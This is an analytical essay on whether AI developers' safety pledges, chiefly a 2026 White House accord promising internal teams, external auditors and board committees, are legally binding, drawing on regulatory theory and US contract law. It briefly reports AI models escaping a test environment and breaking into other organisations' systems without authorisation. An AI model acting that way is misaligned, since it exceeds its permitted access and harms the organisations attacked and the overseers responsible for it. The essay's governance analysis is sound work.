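# Binding commitments of AI developers to build safety institutions

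## What have AI developers promised to build?

Since 2023, AI developers have made a series of public promises about safety. Some concern the technology, such as promises to test a model (the trained program at the core of an AI product) before release or to mark the images it generates. Others concern the company's organisation, such as promises to set up a team that checks its safety measures, let in an outside auditor, make a board committee responsible for oversight, or join competitors in a body that develops common standards.

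The organisational promises affect frontier developers most. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several American states now regulate them, but Congress has moved more slowly. In October, it was still considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

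The most detailed set of organisational promises so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which explains the title. The signatories promised four layers of control, including an external auditor to check whether a company's controls work as the company says. In December the administration and the companies set deadlines, and among the earliest is 31 December 2026, by which each company is to hire its auditor.

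The Accord is voluntary, but a voluntary promise can still bind a company in more than one way.

### Pledges, safeguards and obligations

A pledge is a company's public statement that it will do something, whether or not the law enforces it. In 2023, for example, seven companies made a loose pledge to the White House to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society.

An institution-building commitment is a pledge to create or maintain a standing body or function with staff, powers and funding. The Accord's promise of an internal team to check a company's safety controls is an example. A specific safeguard is a defined protective measure on a model or system, such as a security test before release or a filter on dangerous requests.

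A promise to test models can be hard to distinguish from a promise to build an institution that tests them. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts were to carry out part of the promised testing. A company could keep that promise by hiring a different contractor for every model, without ever creating an institution.

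An obligation is enforceable if an identified party can obtain a legal remedy for its breach, such as a fine, damages or a court order. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois now has a law on safety audits. Such an audit duty is enforceable if the statute gives an official or an injured person the power to act against a developer that skips the audit. A pledge may promise the same audit but differs in what others can do if the developer breaks it.

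A promise can be binding in at least three senses. It is legally binding if someone can go to a court or a regulator when it is broken. It is reputationally binding if breaking it damages the company's standing with customers, employees, investors or officials. It is morally binding if breaking it wrongs someone, even if nobody finds out. For example, a company that quietly never appoints the auditor it promised might face no legal or reputational consequences and still have wronged the people who relied on its word. So there is no contradiction when Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor on a "nonbinding accord" and Trump calls the same document "morally binding".

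Many pledges are fairly clear about what the company owes, but they do not specify to whom it owes this or what remedy that party has if the company does nothing.

### The promises before the Accord

President Joe Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House in July 2023. The fact sheet from that day lists eight commitments, nearly all of them to safeguards or practices, such as testing systems before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), developing a watermarking system, and reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do. The companies also committed to share information on risk across the industry. The fuller text of the commitments brings this closer to an institution, because in it the companies undertook to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards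 on frontier safety.

This promise is modest, because a company can keep it by joining a forum that others have built and staffed, and the forum need not have any authority over its members. Still, the promise required that a forum exist, and four of the seven companies announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, shifted the focus to how companies are run internally. Signatories promised to develop frameworks for accountability and governance, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide sufficient resources. The promise of resources matters because an oversight team can do little without a budget. But each company decides what is sufficient, and it can assign the roles to an existing department without hiring anyone. The commitments also don't specify any powers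 for these roles, such as the power to delay a release.

In December 2024, Chinese developers including DeepSeek made comparable commitments through an industry alliance. These also covered organisation, with the companies agreeing to set up teams or structures responsible for safety. Outsiders can look for a team more easily than for a governance framework, but the existence of a team does not show whether anyone listens to it.

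In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for controlling the speed of AI development. Embedding evaluators was one of his proposals, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

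An embedded evaluator has a continuing presence inside the developer, while an ordinary contractor sees one model for a few weeks before launch. How useful that presence is depends on terms that the word "embedded" leaves open: who picks and pays the evaluators, whether they can examine a training run in progress or only the finished model, and whether they may tell anyone outside the developer if they find something alarming.

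### What the six companies signed

The Accord followed within three weeks. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. In June, as Crowell & Moring recount, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release, but by late September he was speaking of corporate "self-policing".

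The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump published it on Truth Social under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), a report from the progressive outlet Common Dreams. Microsoft sent representatives to the White House gathering and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but neither company is among the six signatories, although both had signed in 2023.

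*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative Western Journal, quotes most of the accord's operative wording, in which each company makes four promises.

- **Internal controls.** The company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
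- **An internal team.** The company will "empower" a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that someone fixes whatever goes wrong.
- **An external auditor.** The company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses independently whether the same controls operate as intended.
- **A board committee.** The company will designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with the problems they find.

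The internal controls are mostly specific safeguards. The other three are commitments to build institutions, and they fit together sensibly, since a team checks the controls, an outsider checks them again, and both report to the directors. As written, this is a clear improvement on a commitment to "establish or join a forum".

The promises leave key terms vague. The signatories said they would "empower" the internal team but listed no powers, and a team that cannot stop anything can only advise. They could also meet this promise largely with what they had, since many AI developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring. The promise of an "independent" board committee does not define the term, which usually refers to directors who hold no management job in the company.

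It is sometimes unclear which company's board is meant. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House's December list of participants has SpaceX instead. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and Alphabet's board is the one with outside directors. These problems are probably solvable, but a contract lawyer would have solved them before anyone signed.

More importantly, the Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of its four layers provides for publishing the auditor's findings. They go to the board committee, which has no duty to pass them on to the government, the other signatories or the public. Business Standard observed that the Accord does not set up a common or government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover anything from an accounting firm to a small research group. A company could pick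 a friendly auditor, give it a narrow brief and file the report away without breaching the Accord's wording.

The companies might fill in some of this later. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and a shared audit standard would be an obvious topic. But competitors take a legal risk when they meet to agree on how they will all behave. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

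The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, which Crowell & Moring read as stopping short of support for legislation now. They added that, regardless of whether anyone requires these controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This sentence is the strongest in the document, and it makes it hard for a signatory to claim later that it had merely endorsed a good idea. But in the same sentence the signatories acknowledge that their commitment does not depend on any legal requirement, and a company's lawyer would surely point to that.

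Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step and "a start", while Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a recipe for disaster.

### The dates of 3 December

For two months the promises had no deadlines. Meanwhile, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an interagency task force on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026); Crowell & Moring list two further officials among its leaders. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies for deceiving consumers, so one of the officials dealing with the signatories runs an enforcement agency, even if enforcement was not his role there.

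Members of the task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House put out a statement. CNA (2026), a Singaporean broadcaster, quoted the statement at length.

| What is due | By when | Verb in the CNA report | Whose verb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | The reporter's, possibly after the White House |
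| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | The reporter's, possibly after the White House |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | The White House's |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | The White House's |

A company that "will aim to" convene a committee has promised only to try, so it can miss its January target without breaking the promise, while a company that has "committed to" convening one cannot. The strength of the auditor pledge is less clear because the news reports may not be using the companies' own verb. CNA's report has "will aim to" and "committed to" inside quotation marks, but its verb for the auditor, "agreed to", is outside them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from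 the Russian state news agency Sputnik, uses "pledged" for the auditor, also outside the quotation. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), an article in a small technology outlet that credits Semafor, applies "will aim" to the measures in general, and if that is right, the auditor pledge is also only a promise to try.

The wording is also weaker where the promise is more specific. The companies only "aim" to have a committee meet by 31 January, which is easy to judge as done or not done. They are "committed" to "minimum internal standards", but a company can set a very low minimum. All of this wording comes from the White House or a reporter describing what the companies said, whereas the executives themselves signed the September text.

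The auditor's job also changed slightly between the two documents. In the September document, an independent auditor was to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. In the December passage that CNA quotes, the company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and the word "independent" does not appear. Assessing controls means examining procedures, logs and the people who run them, while monitoring model safety sounds more like continually testing the models themselves. The December wording might be loose shorthand for the September promise, but if it is meant literally, the job is different and in some respects bigger.

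The order of the dates is also odd. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so for at least January, a company could have an auditor under contract but no agreed minimum to audit it against. One defense is that an auditor hired early can help write the standards, but it would then be checking some of its own work later.

Faisal adds that the year-end items include roadmaps for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The "critical areas" that the new controls are to cover are not yet defined, and there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum developed alongside the 2023 commitments and now has a part in carrying out those of 2026.

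### The auditor pledge as a test case

The six companies' promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 is the easiest of their commitments to examine, because it names the companies and sets a date by which each will either have hired an auditor or not. If this pledge turns out to bind none of them, the vaguer ones are unlikely to.

Each company must, at a minimum, sign a contract with an outside auditor by the end of the year. Faisal notes that this deadline covers only the hiring, and that there is none for finishing an audit. A company that signs an engagement letter on 31 December has met the deadline even if the auditor has not yet seen any log files. Signing may not fulfil the company's September promise, however, which was to have actual assessments done and reported to the board.

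The pledge has several possible recipients. Trump signed the Accord, so perhaps the companies owe the auditor to the United States government, or to the task force that negotiated the date. The heading "Joint Commitment" suggests that they owe it to one another. But the signatories also wrote that every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which could mean that they owe it to everyone the models affect. Who is owed the auditor matters because a remedy normally belongs to the party who was owed the performance, and these recipients have very different means of getting one.

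The Accord provides no remedy for a breach. A company that has no auditor on 1 January 2027 would face no fine or complaints procedure under it, and would not have to explain itself in public. Any legal consequence would have to come from law that existed before the companies signed.

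## How does a duty to build an institution differ from a duty to apply a specific safeguard?

To enforce a company's pledge to hire an auditor, someone must first show that the company broke it. This is easy if the company hired nobody, but much harder if it hired an auditor who looked at very little, because the pledge concerns how the company runs itself and only indirectly how safe its models are. Regulators have long experience with duties of this kind, mostly in food and chemical plants.

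### Three points at which to regulate a firm

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they govern. A technology-based rule governs what the firm does, by prescribing equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets an outcome, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and the firm decides how to meet it. A management-based rule governs planning. The firm must study its hazards, write procedures to control them and check that its staff follow the procedures, but the regulator does not choose the procedures.

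American meat and fish processors work under a management-based rule called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage, finds the points where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check that the limit is met and what to do when it isn't, and it keeps records for the inspector. Under the older system, inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which can't detect bacteria.

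A performance-based rule works well when the regulator can measure the outcome cheaply, because each firm can find its own least costly way to comply. When firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify one good technique and require it. When neither condition holds, a management-based rule may be the best one available, since a firm knows its own processes better than an inspector does. Coglianese and Lazer call this benefit only potential, because the same knowledge puts the firm in the best position to hide a hazard.

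Frontier AI mostly fits the case for management-based rules. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe by waiting for one to happen, tests for dangerous capabilities produce uncertain results, and a technique that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. The fit is imperfect because the firms are few and fairly similar. The federal rule on handling dangerous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, while the Accord covers six companies. Regulators usually can't approve every firm's plan in advance when there are thousands of sites, but they could with six companies if they had staff who understood the plans.

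The Accord's internal team, external auditor and board committee are management-based measures. They determine who looks for problems and who hears about them, but not which protections result. The main difference from the Accord is that Coglianese and Lazer write about rules backed by sanctions.

### Conduct and result

Lawyers also distinguish a duty of conduct, to take certain steps, from a duty of result, to bring about a certain outcome. A surgeon usually owes a patient careful treatment and does not breach that duty merely because the patient dies. A carrier who promises to deliver a piano has a duty of result, so careful handling is not enough if the piano never arrives.

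A duty to build an institution and a duty to apply a safeguard can each be a duty of result in one respect and a duty of conduct in another, so calling the first a duty of conduct and the second a duty of result doesn't distinguish them. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a duty of result for hiring, so a company that searched hard and found nobody has still failed. For safety, it is only a duty of conduct, because a company with an excellent auditor could cause a disaster without breaking the pledge. A promise to filter dangerous requests is also both, since the filter can be in place and still miss something.

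It is therefore more useful to ask which result a pledge guarantees. The Accord's clearest guarantee of a result that outsiders care about directly is its promise to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The December pledge to "aim to" have the board committee meet, by contrast, is only an obligation of conduct.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has an expectation, *E(M)*. Let *P₁* be the expected penalty for failing to plan, and *P₂* the expected penalty for making a plan but not carrying it out. A self-interested firm plans if *E(M)* + *P₁* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* + *P₂* is greater than zero.

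With both penalties at zero, the firm plans only if it expects to profit from planning, and carries out only what is profitable. A company under the Accord is in roughly this position, except that it also risks damage to its reputation.

Sometimes a penalty for failing to plan is enough, because carrying out the plan pays for itself. Massachusetts relies on this in a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But if carrying out the plan costs the firm more than it gains, the regulator must enforce both steps. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

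Enforcing the follow-through can discourage a firm from planning in the first place. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem on which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million, the expected gain becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm would rather not plan.

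The more an adverse finding would harm an AI company, the more reason the company has to choose an auditor who is unlikely to make one. Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because private auditors want to please their clients. A regulator who relies on private auditors therefore has to watch them as well as the firm.

### Point by point

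| | Specific safeguard | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely can anyone define a breach? | Precisely if both the trigger and the protection are measurable; otherwise the dispute moves to the measurement | Precisely for existence (a contract, a meeting), poorly for quality |
| Who can observe a breach? | Outside testers, for protections on a released model; often only the company, for the rest | Anyone, if the company must name the body; only insiders can see whether managers listen to it |
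| Does the duty survive technical change? | Often badly, because thresholds and test methods age | Well, because the body can change its methods |
| How easily can a company meet it in form only? | Less easily, though it can choose a lenient test | Easily, with a narrow brief or a body that has no power |
| What does it cost? | Sometimes little, but a great deal if it delays a launch | Salaries, fees and staff time every year |
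| What happens if nobody foresaw the risk? | Nothing, because no trigger covers it | Someone may notice, if the brief is wide enough |

A precise duty makes trivial breaches as easy to detect as serious ones, and a company can respond to a breach by loosening the duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for catastrophic risks, set a three-month interval for model evaluations. In the October 2024 entry of its public change log for the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had finished one round three days late. This was a clear breach, which the company said posed minimal risk. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

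The same revision removed a requirement to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on drawing out its best performance in tests, because such specifics can go out of date. But the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, has remained through that revision and a complete rewrite.

### An auditor or a limit on release?

The pledge to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 is a duty to build an institution. A duty to apply a specific safeguard instead requires a stated protection for any model released above a stated risk level. For example, a developer might pledge not to release a model that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon unless it is protected by classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

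On 1 January, each company has either kept the auditor pledge or broken it. No company can break the release pledge until a model exceeds the danger level, and someone has to judge whether one has. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining its policy rewrite, describes how hard this was in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

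Anthropic says it interpreted such cases cautiously and applied the stricter protections. A company in a hurry could interpret them less cautiously, and an outsider without access to the same tests would struggle to prove a breach.

But once a company accepts that its model is above the level, the release pledge is much stronger than the auditor pledge, because the company must protect the model or not release it. An auditor might report that the classifiers miss half of the dangerous requests, and the company could still release the model the next day without breaking its promise to hire an auditor.

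An auditor is more useful than a specific safeguard when the rules don't mention the danger. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment, so a limit on releasing models with dangerous knowledge of biology would have been irrelevant. An auditor who examined the test environment might have noticed that it was poorly sealed, though one hired only to check the biology classifiers would not have examined it.

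### Three lines of defence

Companies in other risky industries, especially banks, have long used a standard model, the "three lines of defence", to decide who should check whom. The first line is the people who build and run the products, and who therefore take the risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who set rules for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors so that it doesn't depend on the managers it examines.

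Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies need this third line because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, models can spread quickly, and the risks are inherently hard to assess. He adds that developers do not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. He concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its effectiveness is limited by its staff's ability to spot bad practices.

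The Accord has most of these parts. The people who run the internal controls are the first line, the board committee receives the reports, and the external auditor is an additional check outside the three lines. The internal team is harder to classify. It checks whether controls work, which is an auditor's job, and makes sure that someone fixes the failures, which could be an auditor's follow-up or a manager's job. If the team ends up directing the repairs, it will later inspect its own work.

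A larger gap is that the Accord has the team and the auditor assess whether controls "operate as intended", but not whether they are adequate. A control could therefore pass their assessment even if it is the wrong one. In Schuett's account, internal audit evaluates both the adequacy and the effectiveness of a company's controls.

Schuett also stresses the need to coordinate internal and external checkers, which matters here because the Accord gives both nearly the same task. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists further choices a company must make: what the auditors cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they report. The Accord leaves nearly all of this to the companies. Legislators have neglected the organisational side too, and *Risk management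 in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposed adding a passage on it to the European law's main article on risk management.

### Do planning duties change outcomes?

In HACCP's early years, many companies failed to comply fully, but contamination and illness still fell. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Three years into the programme for fish, most processors still had plans that did not comply. Coglianese and Lazer report that the share of meat samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and that the combined incidence of seven foodborne bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

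So the plants seem to have become cleaner even though their paperwork was poor. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that planning was the cause. The department also had performance standards for salmonella and *E. coli* alongside the planning rule, and those may explain some of the improvement.

The Massachusetts law has a similar problem. The state reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and gave the law some of the credit, but many other New England states without comparable programmes also beat the national average.

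Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, offers better evidence because she compared manufacturing plants subject to state pollution-planning laws with plants that were not. She measured the quantity of toxic chemicals released, efforts to prevent pollution, and how many chemicals the plants reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their releases by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. She concluded that the laws had a measurable positive effect.

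The main weakness is that plants report the inventory's figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compared states that adopted such programmes at different times and also found strong evidence of an effect on pollution. But according to the same study, monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. If reported releases fall after a state passes a planning law, plants may be polluting less or only counting their emissions differently.

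The finding applies only partly to AI. These plants had a legal duty to plan, and people could measure the result by weight. An AI company that has signed the Accord faces no statutory penalty under it and has no agreed unit of risk to report. Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the benefits of such strategies were too unreliable for them to become society's main approach.

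### Anthropic's exchange

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a specific limit and took on more duties to plan and report. Since 2023, it had been publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, regardless of what its competitors did.

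Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so some commitments to specific safeguards remain.

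Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed its main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is a clear example of a duty of conduct.

Outside experts must also review a Risk Report, but only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The terms for these reviewers are much stricter than those for the Accord's auditors. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies, and they are to publish their findings. Anthropic says it limits the requirement to these cases because no well-established organisations or procedures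 exist for such reviews, and it is treating them as an experiment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly in a climate hostile to regulation, and some of the protections it might need for future models were probably more than any single company could provide. For the last reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development.

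In a blog post titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on Anthropic's old promises, and that breaking them would make future trust and coordination harder, with Anthropic and between laboratories and governments. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. In a second post, he called the new text a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

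Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, had expected it to upset some people. On the day of the release, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that the earlier text warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, held that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company won't follow. It left open whether the new policy would do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

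GovAI has a point about honesty, since a limit gives no protection if the company will drop it once it becomes burdensome. But the old limit was still useful because Anthropic had to abandon it in public, explain why and face criticism. A company that has only promised to publish reports can go ahead with a dangerous model without retracting any commitment.

The new duties have at least produced work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, six months after the initial report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027, though this is Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic also kept changing the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five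 months. At least one revision improved the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers.

### Do the two kinds of duty need each other?

Neither kind of duty seems to work alone. If a safeguard applies only above a certain risk level, someone has to judge whether a model is above it, and an auditor needs a standard to audit against. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the two duties in an outline for legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves.

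This is too strong as a general claim. A company that promises a visible label on every generated image doesn't need an audit team to make the promise meaningful, because anyone can generate an image and check for the label. The Massachusetts law also achieved something through planning alone, since many plants found changes worth making anyway.

The claim is much more plausible for dangers that are hard to measure and expensive to fix, and severe AI risks are mostly of this kind. A developer that delays a frontier model can lose revenue and its lead over competitors, so we can't expect it to act on every bad report out of self-interest. Anthropic's own account supports this, since the company says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its old policy's specific standard. That statement deserves some weight because it comes from the post where the company explained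 why it was giving up the stricter approach.

A rule could join the two duties by barring a company from releasing a model while its auditor's finding of a serious failure remains unresolved. Nobody would have to predict the failure, and the auditor's report would have a definite consequence. But because an adverse finding could block a release, companies would be more tempted to hire lenient auditors, so someone other than the company's managers would have to approve the choice. The Accord contains no such rule and lets each company choose its own auditor.

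## Can private parties hold a developer to its pledge in court?

If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January 2027, several parties might want to sue it. A competitor that has paid for its own auditor may feel cheated. A hospital may have bought the company's model because it expected outside checks, and a fault that an auditor would have caught may harm someone. Each would need a recognised type of legal claim, because a broken pledge alone is not grounds to sue. American state law, which would probably govern most of these disputes, has four that might fit: contract, promissory estoppel, charitable trust and negligence.

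The details vary by state. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sets out the common rules in its Restatements, which are the usual reference points. The Restatements aren't law themselves, but courts often follow them.

### Contract

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange for what the other gives. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether a party broke them and what the remedy should be.

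The most promising argument is that the six companies made a contract with one another. They all signed one document under the heading "Joint Commitment", and one promise can be consideration for another. Audits cost money and may delay products, so each company has a commercial reason to want its competitors to face them too.

However, the signatories did not write that each was promising in return for the others' promises. The reason they gave, as The Western Journal quotes it, was that the controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". This sounds like six companies declaring the same intention. A supposed contract with the government has the same problem. Trump signed the Accord, but all four layers are promises by the companies, with nothing promised in return. The companies may have hoped for lighter regulation, but that hope would not count as consideration.

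Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the agreement as voluntary and not legally enforceable. Being voluntary doesn't make an agreement unenforceable, because people enter every valid contract voluntarily. American law doesn't require the parties to intend legal consequences, but a clear sign that they intended none can prevent a contract from forming. Trump called the Accord both "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", and a company's lawyer would argue that "morally binding" meant it was not legally binding.

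The Accord's terms are definite enough that a court could easily decide whether a company had hired any outside auditor by 31 December. It would have much more trouble deciding whether the auditor was independent enough or examined enough, because the Accord leaves the choice of auditor and the testing method open. Courts can fill some gaps from the customs of a trade, but AI auditing is only now developing customs. California's new process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring mention, might eventually help a judge decide who qualifies as an auditor.

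Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how one court treated a loose collection of assurances. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started the rival company xAI, argued that his emails with the other founders between 2015 and 2019 amounted to a contract. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), the judge rejected this but let him argue that the parties had made an implied contract through their conduct, ruling only that his allegations, if true, might be enough. Musk later pursued a different claim instead, so no court decided whether the implied contract existed. The Accord is better evidence than the emails in that it is one signed document, but Musk could at least point to millions of dollars he gave while receiving the assurances.

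Customers and the public would face a further obstacle, because they did not sign the contract. An outsider can enforce a contract only as an intended beneficiary, someone the parties meant the promise to benefit. Someone who would merely be better off if the parties kept their word is an incidental beneficiary and has no claim. Courts are especially strict when a company has promised the government a service for the public. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to supply enough water, and New York's highest court held that the owner could not sue. A developer's promise to provide an auditor looks much like the water company's promise, because the auditor would protect everybody a model might affect.

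Finally, a claimant who proved a breach would also have to prove a loss. A competing signatory could perhaps show that the other company saved money by skipping an audit, but contract damages normally compensate the claimant's loss rather than take away the other side's savings.

### Promissory estoppel

Some promises bind without consideration because someone relied on them. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the claimant must show that the company made a promise, that it should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, that the promise did, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", which often means repaying what the claimant lost by relying on the promise.

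The hospital is probably the best claimant. Suppose it asked suppliers about outside audits, chose a model because of the auditor pledge, and spent money connecting the model to its records. If the company never hired an auditor and the hospital had to switch suppliers, the hospital could ask for the cost of switching. A competing signatory has a weaker claim, because it made the same promise and still benefits from its own audit. An ordinary user who felt reassured by the news but changed nothing has no claim.

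The hospital must also show that the company made a promise and not just a prediction. When General Motors sought tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for its Willow Run plant, it talked of keeping production and jobs there if the market was favourable. It later decided to move the work to Texas, and a trial judge ordered it to stay. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 1993, holding that a company seeking a tax break naturally emphasises its hopes and that such talk is not a promise.

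A pledge to hire an auditor by 31 December is much more specific than anything General Motors told the township. But according to one account of the December meeting, the companies said only that they "will aim" to do it. If that is right, the hospital relied on a stated goal. The public has only second-hand reports of the exact verb, which could decide the case.

Reliance must also be reasonable, and a claimant's doubts can weaken the claim. In Musk's case, OpenAI pointed to his testimony that in 2017 he suspected he was being "swindled". The judge still thought a jury could find that he relied on later assurances, since he kept giving money until September 2020. The issue arose under fraud law, but it would also arise under section 90. A customer who had read widespread reports that the Accord was unenforceable would have to explain why it risked money in reliance on it.

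### Charitable trust and Musk v. OpenAI

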